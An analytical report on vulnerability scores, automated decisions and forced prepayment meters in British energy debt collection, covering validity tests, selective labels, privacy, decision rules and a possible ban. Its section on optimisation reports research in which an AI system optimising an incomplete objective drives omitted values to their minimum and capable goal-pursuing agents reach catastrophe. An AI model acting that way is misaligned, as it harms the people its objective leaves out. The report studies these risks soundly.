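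The scanner uses BART, a 2019 language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it did not need thousands of labelled letters. To check for financial hardship, it turns the theme into a statement and estimates whether the letter supports it. This avoids training on a faulty label, but the department still had to choose the themes, their wording and the confidence score at which the scanner flags a letter. It also needed letters with known answers to test whether the scanner worked.

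It had few of these. Before the scanner went live, developers tested it on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. DWP reports that it passed all these tests. But a scanner that missed 18% of the letters on a theme would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right (0.82¹⁵), and invented letters may be clearer than one from somebody in distress. After launch, staff checked the scanner's output every day and adjusted its thresholds. Checking flagged letters can reveal false alarms, but finding missed cases requires checking the letters that the scanner did not flag.

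The department uses a similar tool on the messages that people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send its staff through an online journal. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the algorithm predicts from a message's words whether the writer may be at risk. It covers about two million messages a month. Today's larger language models would probably interpret a confused letter or message better than BART does.

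Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists support for vulnerable customers among energy companies' current uses of AI, alongside forecasting demand and planning networks. Besides the suppliers' tools for analysing emails and calls, one of the most established examples is Spotlight, a UK Power Networks project that uses AI to find people who may belong on the Priority Services Register. The company runs power lines in London and the south and east of England. According to Utility Week, its register has grown from about 1.5 million customers in 2023 to about 3.1 million.

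Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because registers have been growing elsewhere, and the total does not show how many eligible people remain unregistered. Mistakes are less harmful here because the company owns wires and sends no household bills, so a false alarm might mean an unnecessary text message during a power cut. The project also distinguishes people at increased risk in a power cut, people who may be unable to pay, and people whom the move to low-carbon energy could leave behind (Burton, 2024, *Precision support for vulnerable customers in the age of data-driven networks*). A wealthy man on a ventilator is in the first group but may not be in either of the others. A model that found him would serve the network company well but would be little use for setting repayment rates.

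Another network company tried to find vulnerability in electricity readings alone. *VENICE WP2c Modelling Approach & Findings* (Wadsworth, 2023) reports that the project team had data from 5,691 homes but no record of which were vulnerable, so they simulated the signs. To represent someone losing a job, they raised a home's electricity use between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. and shifted its evening use later. They then measured how large the change had to be for the model to detect it. This tests whether a model can detect a change in routine, but not whether people who lose their jobs use electricity in that way. Some might turn everything off to save money. People whose readings did match the pattern might instead have retired, had a baby or started working from home.

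### Does the score track vulnerability or failure to pay?

To check construct validity, or how well a measure captures its concept, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, borrow several methods from the social sciences. An energy supplier could use them as follows:

- **Face validity:** would the score look reasonable to someone who knows the subject? A score that rose with the number of unopened letters might pass. This is a weak test, useful mainly for rejecting absurd measures.
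- **Convergent validity:** does the score agree with another measure of the same thing, such as a welfare officer's judgement? Agreement means little if the officer and the model both relied on the register.
- **Predictive validity:** does the score predict a related event later? An American child welfare tool trained to predict which children the authorities would remove from home also identified children more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries.
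- **Discriminant validity:** does the score avoid measuring something else?

Discriminant validity, which means that a score measures vulnerability and not something else, matters most in debt collection because the score could easily measure failure to pay instead. The traditional check, that measures of unrelated concepts should be unrelated, is too strict here. Illness and unemployment make people fall behind on their bills, so a good vulnerability score should be somewhat correlated with late payment.

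Coston proposes a comparison instead. A valid score should predict an acceptable outcome better than an unacceptable one. For an energy supplier, the acceptable outcome could be a welfare officer's finding, after a visit, that prepayment would be unsafe. The unacceptable outcome would be late payment. The test then has four steps:

1. Set some accounts aside and use them to convert the score into two probabilities, one that prepayment is unsafe and one that the customer will pay late.
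2. For each remaining account, calculate how far each probability was from what happened. One common measure is the squared error. If the model gave a 20% chance of an unsafe finding and the officer found prepayment unsafe, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.
3. Subtract the error for the unsafe finding from the error for late payment.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the differences are reliably above zero.

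If they are, the score passes. If they are not, the result is inconclusive, because the score may actually be measuring late payment or the sample may be too small. Coston designed the test so that a score with this fault has only a small chance of passing, usually 5%. The test can also compare several acceptable outcomes at once, which would suit a supplier that had both visit reports and medical evidence.

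Coston tried the method on models that predict first-year law school grades from applicants' test scores and earlier grades. The test showed that a standard model predicted success in law school better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. A version trained to hide race looked acceptable by simple correlations, but the test cast doubt on it too.

In energy debt decisions, a useless vulnerability score could pass this test if unsafe findings are much rarer than late payments. Suppose officers find prepayment unsafe for 5% of accounts, 30% of customers pay late, and a supplier uses a random number as its vulnerability score. Converting that score into probabilities gives every account a 5% chance of an unsafe finding and a 30% chance of late payment. The average squared error of such a guess is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how common the outcome is. The random number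 would pass because its error is much larger for late payment (0.21) than for an unsafe finding (0.0475).

Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the result. This corrects badly scaled probabilities, but rare outcomes still produce smaller errors, which may partly explain the result for race, since the data recorded 93% of applicants as white. Giving every applicant a 93% chance of being white produces an average squared error of about 0.065, compared with 0.25 for a 50% guess on an outcome that splits applicants in half.

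A supplier could correct for this by measuring how much the score improves on the simple guess.

| Invented score | Unsafe finding | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the simple guess | 0.0475 | 0.2100 |
| Error of the score | 0.0450 | 0.1680 |
| Improvement | 5% | 20% |

This score passes the original comparison, because 0.0450 is smaller than 0.1680. But it improves the prediction of late payment four times as much as that of an unsafe finding. A supplier that used it to decide whom to protect would mostly be sorting people by how they pay.

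Neither energy study ran a test like this. The Queensland models would probably fail the corrected version, since they were built only to predict late payment. The gas study would need new labels for a fair test, because its definition of vulnerability already included customers in debt.

### Harm that nobody could observe

Welfare visits would provide better labels than payment records, but a supplier visits only some homes and switches only some to prepayment. It cannot observe what prepayment would have done to a household it did not switch. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

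Suppose 200 indebted customers have lung disease. Experienced staff recognise the 150 most serious cases and leave them on credit meters. They switch the other 50 to prepayment meters, and five of them (10%) come to harm. If healthy customers on prepayment come to harm at the same rate, a model trained on the switched households will predict the same risk of harm with or without lung disease.

Now suppose that 60% of the serious cases would have come to harm on prepayment. Across all 200 customers, 95, or nearly half, would have been harmed. The model's estimate is far too low because the staff were good at keeping serious cases off prepayment. If the supplier then replaced the staff with the model, it would start switching those customers to prepayment.

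More data of the same kind would not help, since every new record would come from someone the staff had judged safe. In principle, a supplier could get unbiased data by switching households to prepayment at random, but no regulator should allow that for people with lung disease. The supplier could instead study seriously ill people who are already on prepayment because they moved into a home with a prepayment meter. The comparison would be imperfect, since they may differ from other customers in income or housing, but it would be much better than treating the 50 mild cases as typical.

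The gas study has a related problem. Its flag recorded support the supplier had already given, so anyone the supplier had overlooked counted as not vulnerable. The support may also have changed how people used gas. A pensioner with a grant might heat the living room all day, and the model could learn that steady heating signals vulnerability. An equally poor pensioner with no grant and a cold living room would then look safe. Ushakova suggests recording when support began, so that researchers could compare a household's use before and after.

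### The cost to privacy

People often have good reasons to keep private the information that would improve these models. Half-hourly smart meter readings already suggest when someone is at home. Wadsworth reports that they are too coarse to identify medical equipment reliably, and that readings every ten seconds might do better. But a company that could detect a breathing machine from such readings could also learn a great deal about people who don't have one. The law would also have to change before network companies could access individual households' smart meter data.

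Removing personal details protects people but can make a model less useful. Bashar and colleagues replaced exact ages with ranges and addresses with small census areas. They acknowledge that privacy rules make many useful predictors unavailable. DWP removes identifying details from letters before scanning them, and deletes the text afterwards. It also states in its record that the data contain no protected characteristics, such as disability. That is hard to reconcile with using the scanner to look for signs of mental illness, which can itself be a disability. Without these details, it is also harder to check whether the scanner misses letters from some groups more often than others.

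Privacy is a stronger objection when the benefit to the customer is small. A scanner that reads a letter to the department and alerts someone to a risk of suicide uses information the writer chose to send. A supplier that analyses every customer's meter readings to find the 5% who are vulnerable also makes sensitive inferences about the other 95%. With the invented model, more than 5,000 of those customers would be wrongly recorded as vulnerable.

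### When a vulnerability score helps the debt collector

A score can also harm the people it correctly identifies. Someone who fears disconnection may pay sooner than someone who has a larger income and would suffer less from it. A supplier that knew which customers were frightened could call them first or ask them for more money. Nothing in the score would prevent this, and the calls might seem like extra care.

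The Queensland study shows that the same predictions can serve both purposes. Bashar and colleagues recommend using them to offer payment plans before customers get into trouble, but also list better cash flow and less bad debt among the benefits. They describe sorting customers into those who will definitely pay, those who definitely won't and those in between. An adviser could use that list to arrange help, and a collections manager could use it to decide whom to pursue. American utilities already use scores for collections, to set how soon a late payer faces disconnection.

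Listening for vulnerability can be profitable. *The Signal Comes Before the Data* (Parande, 2026), an article by an executive at the outsourcing company Firstsource, describes a British energy supplier whose advisers began listening earlier for customers' difficulties. The cash they collected per call rose from £117 to £159, and complaints about the Priority Services Register halved. This is a vendor's account of its own service. Collections may have risen because people are more likely to keep up a payment plan they can afford, but the same figures could result from advisers persuading anxious customers to hand over their food money. To tell the two apart, the supplier would have to find out whether the customers who paid more were still heating their homes a month later.

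## How should vulnerability enter an automated decision?

A supplier that has a vulnerability score must still decide how its software will use it. The same score can lead the supplier to keep a family on its credit meter or move them to prepayment, depending on the formula.

In the table, *R* is the debt that prepayment would recover from a household, *p* is the probability that prepayment would seriously harm someone there, and *H* is the size of that harm in money.

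| Design | The program switches a household only if |
|---|---|
| A price on harm | *p* × *H* is less than *R* |
| A hard constraint | the household has no protected flag |
| A limit on risk | *p* is below a fixed level |
| A burden of proof | someone has confirmed that prepayment would be safe |
| Referral | *p* is very low, or a person has approved the switch |

### Putting a price on harm

The first design subtracts expected harm, *pH*, from the money recovered, *R*. The program maximises the sum of *x*(*R* − *pH*) over all households, where *x* is 1 if it switches a household and 0 if not. Switching a household adds *R* − *pH* to the total, so the program should do so only when this amount is positive, that is, when *p* is less than *R*/*H*.

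Suppose prepayment would recover £400. If *H* is the £1,000 that suppliers owed for a wrongful installation, the threshold is 400/1,000, or 40%. If *H* is £60,000, the Treasury value of a healthy year of life that Ofgem used in its impact assessment, the threshold is 0.67%. The program accepts sixty times as much risk with the lower value of *H*.

In the earlier 100,000-account example, 0.55% of the households that the invented model cleared were missed cases. If each of those people would lose a healthy year on prepayment, a £400 debt would pass the stricter test, but a £300 debt, whose threshold is 0.5%, would fail. Not every vulnerable household comes to harm on prepayment, though, and nobody has measured the fraction that does. If it were one in ten, the probability would fall to 0.055%, and any debt above about £33 would pass.

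Pricing harm is useful because someone has to write down what they think harm is worth, and others can then object. It also accounts for degrees of risk, unlike a yes-or-no flag. But protection weakens as the debt grows, even though owing more doesn't make a cold home any safer, and it disappears once the debt exceeds *H*, the price put on harm. With *H* at £60,000, someone who owes £3,000 would need a 5% risk of harm to be protected.

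*R* is also easy to set too high. If a payment plan would recover £250 of the £400, prepayment recovers only £150 more, and the two thresholds fall to 15% and 0.25%. A program that credited prepayment with the whole £400 would accept a risk almost three times as high as it should.

A supplier that took *H* from its own accounts would set it too low, because it pays compensation only when somebody discovers a wrongful installation. If one in four were discovered, each wrongful installation would cost the supplier £250 on average. That is less than the £400 it recovers, so the program would switch everyone.

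### A rule that money cannot buy out

Under a hard constraint, the program maximises the sum of *x* × *R*, with *x* = 0 for every household with a protected flag. This protects a flagged household whether it owes £400 or £4,000.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes between objectives based on the outcomes of an AI system's actions and objectives based on the actions themselves. A ban on disconnecting a home with a ventilator is of the second kind. The program doesn't need to forecast what would happen to the person on the ventilator, so a bad forecast cannot undo the protection.

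The program always has a permitted option, because leaving every household on its credit meter satisfies all the bans. A regulator can therefore keep adding protected categories without the constraints conflicting, as they can in some systems, although each new category may reduce the debt recovered.

The weakness is that the constraint protects only flagged households, and the flag can miss vulnerable ones. In effect, the program gives infinite weight to harm to flagged households and none to harm to anyone else, including those who just miss the definition. A supplier can reduce this problem by combining the two designs, with an absolute ban for flagged households and a weight on harm to the rest.

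### Limiting the risk

A supplier could instead refuse to switch any household whose probability of harm is above, say, 0.5%. This protects people who have no vulnerability flag, and the limit stays the same however large the debt is.

It is hard to know whether a probability that small is correct. If the true rate of harm were 0.5%, a supplier that switched 600 households would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harm (0.995⁶⁰⁰). It would therefore need roughly 600 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below a limit of 0.5%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. If only 20 of the 600 households included someone with lung disease, the overall result would be weak evidence about the risk to those 20.

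Small probabilities also add up. If 0.55% of cleared households are missed cases, a batch of 100 has a 43% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 1,000 is almost certain to. A manager may therefore prefer to cap the sum of *p* over all switched households.

A limit on total risk can lead the program to choose the household at greatest risk. Suppose the supplier has two percentage points of risk left under the limit. One household owes £1,500 and has a 2% risk of harm. Four others each owe £300 and have a 0.5% risk. Switching the first household recovers £1,500, while switching the other four recovers £1,200 for the same total risk, so the program picks the first.

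The program ranks households by debt per unit of risk. The household it chose has a debt of £1,500 and a risk of 0.02, which gives £75,000, compared with £60,000 for each of the others. The limit therefore has the same effect as setting a price on harm between those two figures, but nobody had to choose or defend that price. A limit on each household's risk avoids this.

### When silence counts as vulnerability

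Most of these designs treat a household that nobody has heard from as an ordinary household with missing data. Under a burden of proof, the program instead sets *x* = 0 unless the supplier holds recent evidence that prepayment would be safe, so the couple with the unopened letters would stay on their credit meter.

A household's failure to reply can be evidence that it is vulnerable. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 indebted households are vulnerable, and that 60% of vulnerable households never reply, compared with 30% of the others. The silent group would contain 3,000 vulnerable households and 28,500 others, so a silent household would have a 9.5% chance of being vulnerable (3,000/31,500), almost double the 5% rate among all indebted households.

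Sparing all 31,500 would forgo £400 each, or £12.6 million in total, which is £4,200 for every vulnerable household protected. If a healthy year is valued at £60,000, this would be worth doing as long as at least 7% of the silent vulnerable households would otherwise lose a healthy year. The actual cost should be lower, since the supplier could still collect some of the money in other ways.

This design gives suppliers an incentive to find out who lives in a home, whereas the industry's promise never to "knowingly" disconnect a vulnerable customer can give them an incentive not to ask.

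People who can pay might learn to ignore the letters. The cost per vulnerable household protected would rise from £4,200 to £8,000 if the share of other households that never reply rose from 30% to 60%. A supplier could also weaken the rule by accepting poor evidence, such as a box that a call handler ticked two years ago, so the rule would have to state what counts as proof and how long it stays valid.

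### Sending the case to a person

Referral lets the program decide the clear cases and sends the rest to staff. It needs two limits. The program automatically switches households below the lower limit and leaves those above the upper limit alone.

Suppose a review costs *c*, and that the reviewer catches a fraction *q* of the households that would come to harm and never spares a safe one by mistake. Each harmful case that the reviewer catches saves *H* but gives up *R*. Review is therefore better than automatic switching when

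*p* × *q* × (*H* − *R*) > *c*.

Review is better than leaving the household alone when the money recovered from safe households exceeds the cost of reviewing plus the net cost of the harm that the reviewer misses:

(1 − *p*) × *R* > *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × (*H* − *R*).

The table applies both conditions to a debt of £400, a review that costs £50 and a harm of £60,000.

| Harmful cases the reviewer catches | Refer if the risk is above | Leave alone if the risk is above |
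|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.17% | 1.2% |

A perfect reviewer is worth consulting about nearly every household. A reviewer who misses half the harmful cases is useful only within a narrow range of risk, and above a risk of 1.2% the supplier should take no action against the household, without asking for a review. Human review therefore does little for high-risk households unless the reviewer is very good at spotting harm.

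There is little evidence on how good reviewers are. The magistrates who approved warrants from spreadsheets refused about one in 7,100, which suggests that they corrected almost nothing. People can also ignore a tool that might have helped. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received recommendations about which employment programme would most help each jobseeker, and largely ignored them. The paper also describes a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, enough to make staff stop paying attention.

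None of these cases gives a value for *q*. A supplier could estimate its own *q* by adding test files with known answers to the reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers get right.

The information available to the reviewer also matters. Someone who reads the same file as the program cannot find an illness that nobody recorded. Because British Gas's agents were at the door and could ask questions, they found some vulnerabilities that the company's records and the courts had missed.

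### What the guidance and the law require

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and tells companies to consider that people may trust an AI system too much or too little. Companies should record the basis of AI decisions and let users escalate any that appear incorrect, biased or opaque. Customers who are not online may be missing from training data, so Ofgem suggests finding other ways to reach them.

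Ofgem encourages the sector to adopt its AI guidance as good practice, so the guidance creates no new duties. But a supplier is still responsible if its software breaks a licence condition, and Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. None of the examples in the guidance covers debt collection or forced prepayment. The guidance defines AI as systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, which would probably exclude a fixed rule such as the £200 debt trigger, although the licence applies to both AI and fixed rules.

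Data protection law covers fixed rules as well as learned models. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Moving a family to a meter that can cut off its heating would probably count as significant. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

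In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a supplier whose employees approve whatever action a vulnerability score indicates.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make more decisions without a person, as long as they provide similar safeguards. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and it keeps stricter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A program that checks health codes before switching an indebted customer's meter may therefore need a person to take part in the decision, but one that ignores health may not. A supplier that wanted to avoid paying reviewers would then have a reason to ignore health, although its licence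 requires it to look for vulnerability.

### Better predictions or more visits?

A supplier with money to spend on protection could improve its model or send staff to more homes. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, developed a way to compare the two. They judge a system by the share of the worst-off people it finds, then calculate the prediction-access ratio:

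gain from checking slightly more people ÷ gain from slightly better prediction.

A prediction-access ratio of 2 means that checking one percentage point more of the population finds twice as many additional people as improving the model to explain one percentage point more of the variation in outcomes. If the cost of the extra checks divided by the cost of the better model is below this ratio, the money should go on checks.

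Suppose a supplier has 100,000 indebted accounts. Visiting another 1% of them at £50 each would cost £50,000, and improving the model by one point would cost £200,000. The visits cost a quarter as much, so the supplier should pay for them unless the better model would find more than four times as many people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved their results for a simple case in which outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. Checking more people usually helps more than improving prediction if the predictive model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and staff can check no more people than the worst-off group contains. Better prediction helps more when the model explains very little or nearly all of the variation, because a first model is a big improvement on guessing and a nearly perfect one can gain a lot from its last corrections.

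They found a similar pattern in records of 553,980 periods of unemployment in Germany. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year. Checking the 10% of cases with the longest predictions would have found 28% of these long periods, and checking 25% would have found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would have had to check about 40% of all cases. A simpler model that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer.

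The calculation assumes that false alarms do no harm. That is reasonable for welfare visits, since an unnecessary visit wastes £50 and perhaps annoys someone. It is less reasonable if every flag also stops the supplier from recovering a debt.

Ofgem's rules already require at least one visit before a prepayment meter is installed involuntarily, so better prediction cannot replace that visit. The comparison between better prediction and more staff is more useful for customers already on prepayment, where the supplier has to choose whom to check on. If the supplier can reach only a few of these customers, the German results suggest hiring another welfare officer before buying a better model.

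### Why optimisation makes a proxy worse

A score can be fairly accurate for the whole population and much less accurate for the households a program picks. Suppose a program switches the 1,000 households with the lowest vulnerability scores. Some are safe, but others are there because the score underestimates their vulnerability, and selecting the lowest scores concentrates these errors in the chosen group.

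Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse this effect mathematically. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, a proxy equals the true goal plus an error. Let the goal be how safe a household would be on prepayment. If safety and error both follow bell curves, the average true safety of households that score above a high cut-off is about

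(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × the cut-off,

where *a* is the variance of true safety, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is the covariance between them. Safety and the cut-off both count from the average household.

If safety and error vary equally and are unrelated (*a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0), the fraction is one half, so households that score four units above average are only about two units safer than average. Using the score still helps, but less than it appears to. As the cut-off rises, the score also ranks the households above it less reliably.

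The result can be worse if the score is most wrong about the people in most danger. A pensioner who pays on time by leaving the heating off might look safer than almost anyone. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = −1.2, the fraction is minus one third, so households that score three units safer than average would be about one unit less safe than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selecting on the proxy still serves the goal if the goal varies more than the error, but in this example the error varies more.

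Rare but enormous errors are another danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if extreme errors in a score are more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and pushing the score higher can make results on the goal worse. They suggest a rough limit on how selective to be with such errors. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The danger is much smaller when errors follow a bell curve.

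An estimated probability of harm can be off by at most 100 percentage points, but dividing a household's debt by that estimate can produce a much larger error. If the program estimates a 0.01% risk for someone whose true risk is 5%, the household's debt per unit of risk will be 500 times what it should be. A program that ranks households by this ratio under a limit on total harm would put that household near the top of its list. Setting a minimum value for the estimated probability would prevent the most extreme errors.

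An objective can also leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles into a final state, everything missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system reward two of four qualities, and overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

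Suppose a program sets the weekly debt deduction for a household that can top up by £30 and needs £25 of energy. If the objective counts only the debt repaid each week, the program will raise the deduction from £5 towards £30, until nothing is left for heating. The first £5 may help the household by reducing its debt, but any further deduction cuts into the energy it needs.

The result assumes that the machine keeps optimising for as long as it can, that gains in what it counts eventually require losses in something it omits, and that those losses can grow large enough to outweigh the gains. A real supplier might stop well before £30, because a household that gets no energy for its money will probably stop topping up and repay nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on much larger risks, notes that proxies do not always become harmful under optimisation, and recommends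 testing them in the conditions where a system will use them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to stop the machine from changing anything its objective omits. For the weekly deduction, that would mean keeping the household's energy spending at its previous level. The second is to let the machine make only small changes before a person reviews the result and revises the objective. A supplier could raise deductions by at most £1 a month and check how many homes lost supply before raising them again.

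Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces useful results. A program that chooses between two meter settings is far less capable, but it also becomes safer when it has fewer ways to raise its score. For example, a program that can switch a meter, set the deduction and refuse extra credit has three ways to take money from the same household.

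### High risk, or harm caused by the meter?

A supplier with a perfect vulnerability score might still protect the wrong people, because some households are in danger whatever the supplier does and others are in danger only on prepayment. Liu and colleagues distinguish two rules for choosing whom to treat. One uses the expected outcome if nobody acts, E[*Y*(0)], and the other uses the expected difference that the action makes, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].

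For energy debt, *Y*(0) can stand for harm on a payment plan and *Y*(1) for harm on prepayment. The table gives invented probabilities for three households.

| Household | Harm on a plan | Harm on prepayment | Added by prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with severe heart failure, whose wife runs the meter | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| Care worker with recurrent depression | 2% | 25% | 23 points |
| Market trader paid in cash | 10% | 4% | −6 points |

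A program that protected people in order of their current risk would put the man with heart failure first, the trader second and the care worker last. But the meter would raise the care worker's risk the most, and the trader is better off on prepayment. The price-on-harm formula should therefore use the probability of harm that prepayment adds. If *p* is the total risk on prepayment, the formula overstates the harm the meter would do to the man with heart failure and treats prepayment as harmful to the trader when it would help.

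The people at highest risk are often not the people an intervention helps most. One American programme used an algorithm to score unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they would probably claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues report that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, courts used risk scores to recommend supervision for people awaiting trial. The estimated effect of supervision on missed court dates was slightly greater for high-risk people, but it differed considerably between racial groups with similar risk scores.

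Prediction is enough when an action's effect is already known. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying it doesn't change the weather and everyone knows it keeps off rain. A doctor choosing a drug, however, needs to know how it will affect the patient. The decision to cut the power to someone on a ventilator is like the umbrella decision, because nobody needs a study to know what would happen. The decision about the care worker is more like the doctor's, because the danger depends on how she and the meter interact.

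Effects are much harder to estimate than risks, partly because of the selective labels problem. Researchers must compare similar households, some on prepayment and others on payment plans, and know everything that influenced which households the supplier switched.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there are also moral reasons to protect people at high risk, even if the action adds little to that risk. A supplier might reasonably refuse to add even one percentage point to the risk facing a man with severe heart failure. Ofgem's do-not-install list already protects him because of his illness, regardless of how much the meter would add to his risk. The care worker's protection still depends on an individual assessment.

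### Letting households set their own priorities

In all these designs, the supplier has to judge what matters to a household it may know very little about. A household could provide some of that information by ranking what it wants to keep running when money is short. Marathe and Roald built their 2023 rationing program around such a ranking.

The program converts each appliance's position into a weight. With four appliances, it takes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and scales them to add up to one, which gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. It divides the household's credit into a daily budget and sets a minimum balance for each appliance. When the balance drops below an appliance's minimum, the household's display can show a suggestion to switch it off, or a smart switch can turn it off automatically. Low-priority appliances go off first, while there is still credit for the others.

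Marathe and Roald (2024), in *Energy Management for Prepaid Customers*, simplified the method so that it needs only each appliance's average daily use. The new version ranks appliances by their value per dollar of electricity and funds the highest-ranked first. In tests on real household data, it performed about as well as more complicated versions.

That calculation can override the household's ranking. In the 2023 case study, the household ranked its refrigerator first, followed by its air compressor, microwave and washing machine, which used 41, 28, 3.6 and 2 kilowatt-hours respectively over the test period. Dividing each appliance's weight by its energy use puts the washing machine first, then the microwave, because both use so little energy. If the household could afford only 30 kilowatt-hours, the 2024 method would run those two in full and leave 24.4 for the refrigerator. That would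 run the refrigerator about 60% of the time, and food would spoil while it was off. The researchers chose how much the household's ranking counts. A rule that met the refrigerator's full energy need first would follow the household's wishes more closely but score lower on the program's objective.

A ranking can protect someone who does not want to discuss their health, because a person who uses a breathing machine can rank it first without telling the supplier why. It works less well for the care worker, who might be in bed when a message appears on the display, though automatic switches would make her credit last longer. A ranking also only divides up the credit a household already has, so one that cannot afford to heat a single room will still be cold.

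Suppliers could extend the idea by letting households rank the weekly debt deduction alongside their appliances. A household could rank the deduction below the heating and the refrigerator but above the washing machine. The meter would then collect the debt only after setting aside enough for heating and refrigeration. Suppliers would wait longer for their money, but they could apply the rule without deciding whether the household was vulnerable.

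## Would protecting every household work better?

A prepayment meter that puts credit toward heating before debt protects a household without anyone judging how vulnerable it is. A ban on all involuntary installations of prepayment meters would apply the same principle more widely. Even if suppliers couldn't reliably identify vulnerable households, they wouldn't need to, because every indebted household would stay on its credit meter.

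In the earlier notation, the program sets *x* = 0 for everyone, so it doesn't need *v* or any proxy for it. There are no missed cases, but every household that could safely have used a prepayment meter becomes a false alarm. In the four-household example, the supplier gives up the £350 it could safely have recovered from C and D, but the ban protects household B, which the register missed.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many households resemble B and how much more debt goes unpaid. Ofgem has no power to ban involuntary installations, so Parliament would have to pass a law. In the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *British Gas fined £20m over forced prepayment meter scandal*, Simon Francis asked for a ban to be included in the forthcoming Energy Independence Bill.

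### The ban on cutting off water

England and Wales have had a ban of this kind for water since 1999. Before then, a water company could disconnect a household that did not pay, and companies argued that they could also restrict its water supply. The Act that removed both powers became law on 30 June 1999, according to the *Water Industry Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999). Scotland and Northern Ireland regulate their own water, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2000).

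The ban in the *Water Industry Act 1999* depends on the type of premises. It covers houses, caravans, houseboats and sheltered accommodation, and places such as schools and hospitals. A water company's software can therefore apply the rule without any information about the people inside.

Parliament acted to protect public health, according to *Bad debt in water industry* (2018), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. Oxera reports that companies wrote off £69 million of household debt in 1998–99, or 1.3% of the revenue they billed, and £114 million, or 2.2%, in 2004–05. The cost of collecting unpaid bills also rose, from £2.44 to £2.82 per household.

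Total billing, calculated from these percentages, stayed at a little over £5 billion, so larger bills do not explain the increase. If write-offs had remained at 1.3%, they would have been about £47 million lower in 2004–05. But the ban began everywhere in England and Wales at once, so there are no unaffected companies to use as a comparison. Changes in household incomes or in how companies dealt with old debts could explain some of the £47 million.

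Water companies cannot threaten to cut off anyone's supply, but they lose only about 3% of their revenue to bad debt, compared with 1.5% in energy.

Some of the gap may come from the order in which people pay their bills. CPAG tells debt advisers to treat water arrears as a non-priority debt because water companies cannot disconnect customers. A similar ban on energy disconnections could make gas and electricity bills a lower priority too, and those bills are much larger.

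### What would a ban cost in energy?

Ofgem estimated the extra bad debt from a full ban alongside the cost of its category rules.

| Scenario | Category rules | Full ban | Extra cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | £88m | £472m | £384m |
| Cautious | £354m | £619m | £265m |
| Worst case | £731m | £996m | £265m |

The cautious figure for the ban is probably too low. Assuming that protected households pay less adds £266 million to the cost of the category rules but only £147 million to the cost of a full ban, even though the ban covers the same households and many others. If the assumption added at least £266 million to the cost of the ban too, the ban would cost at least £738 million. If energy's bad debt rate doubled to match water's, the extra cost would be £1,072 million, slightly above Ofgem's worst case.

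Whether a ban is worth the extra £384 million depends on how much harm the category rules fail to prevent. The higher of the two benefit estimates in Ofgem's summary, £795 million, is about £2,200 for each household Ofgem expected to lose supply. A ban would have to keep roughly 180,000 more households a year from losing supply to justify the extra cost at that value, or about twice as many using the £386 million estimate that Ofgem considered most likely. Suppliers fitted about 94,000 prepayment meters under warrant in 2022 and switched other households remotely, and the category rules already protect many of these households. If each household would lose only 28 hours of supply a year, the average that Fawcett and colleagues found, the ban would have to protect more than three million more households.

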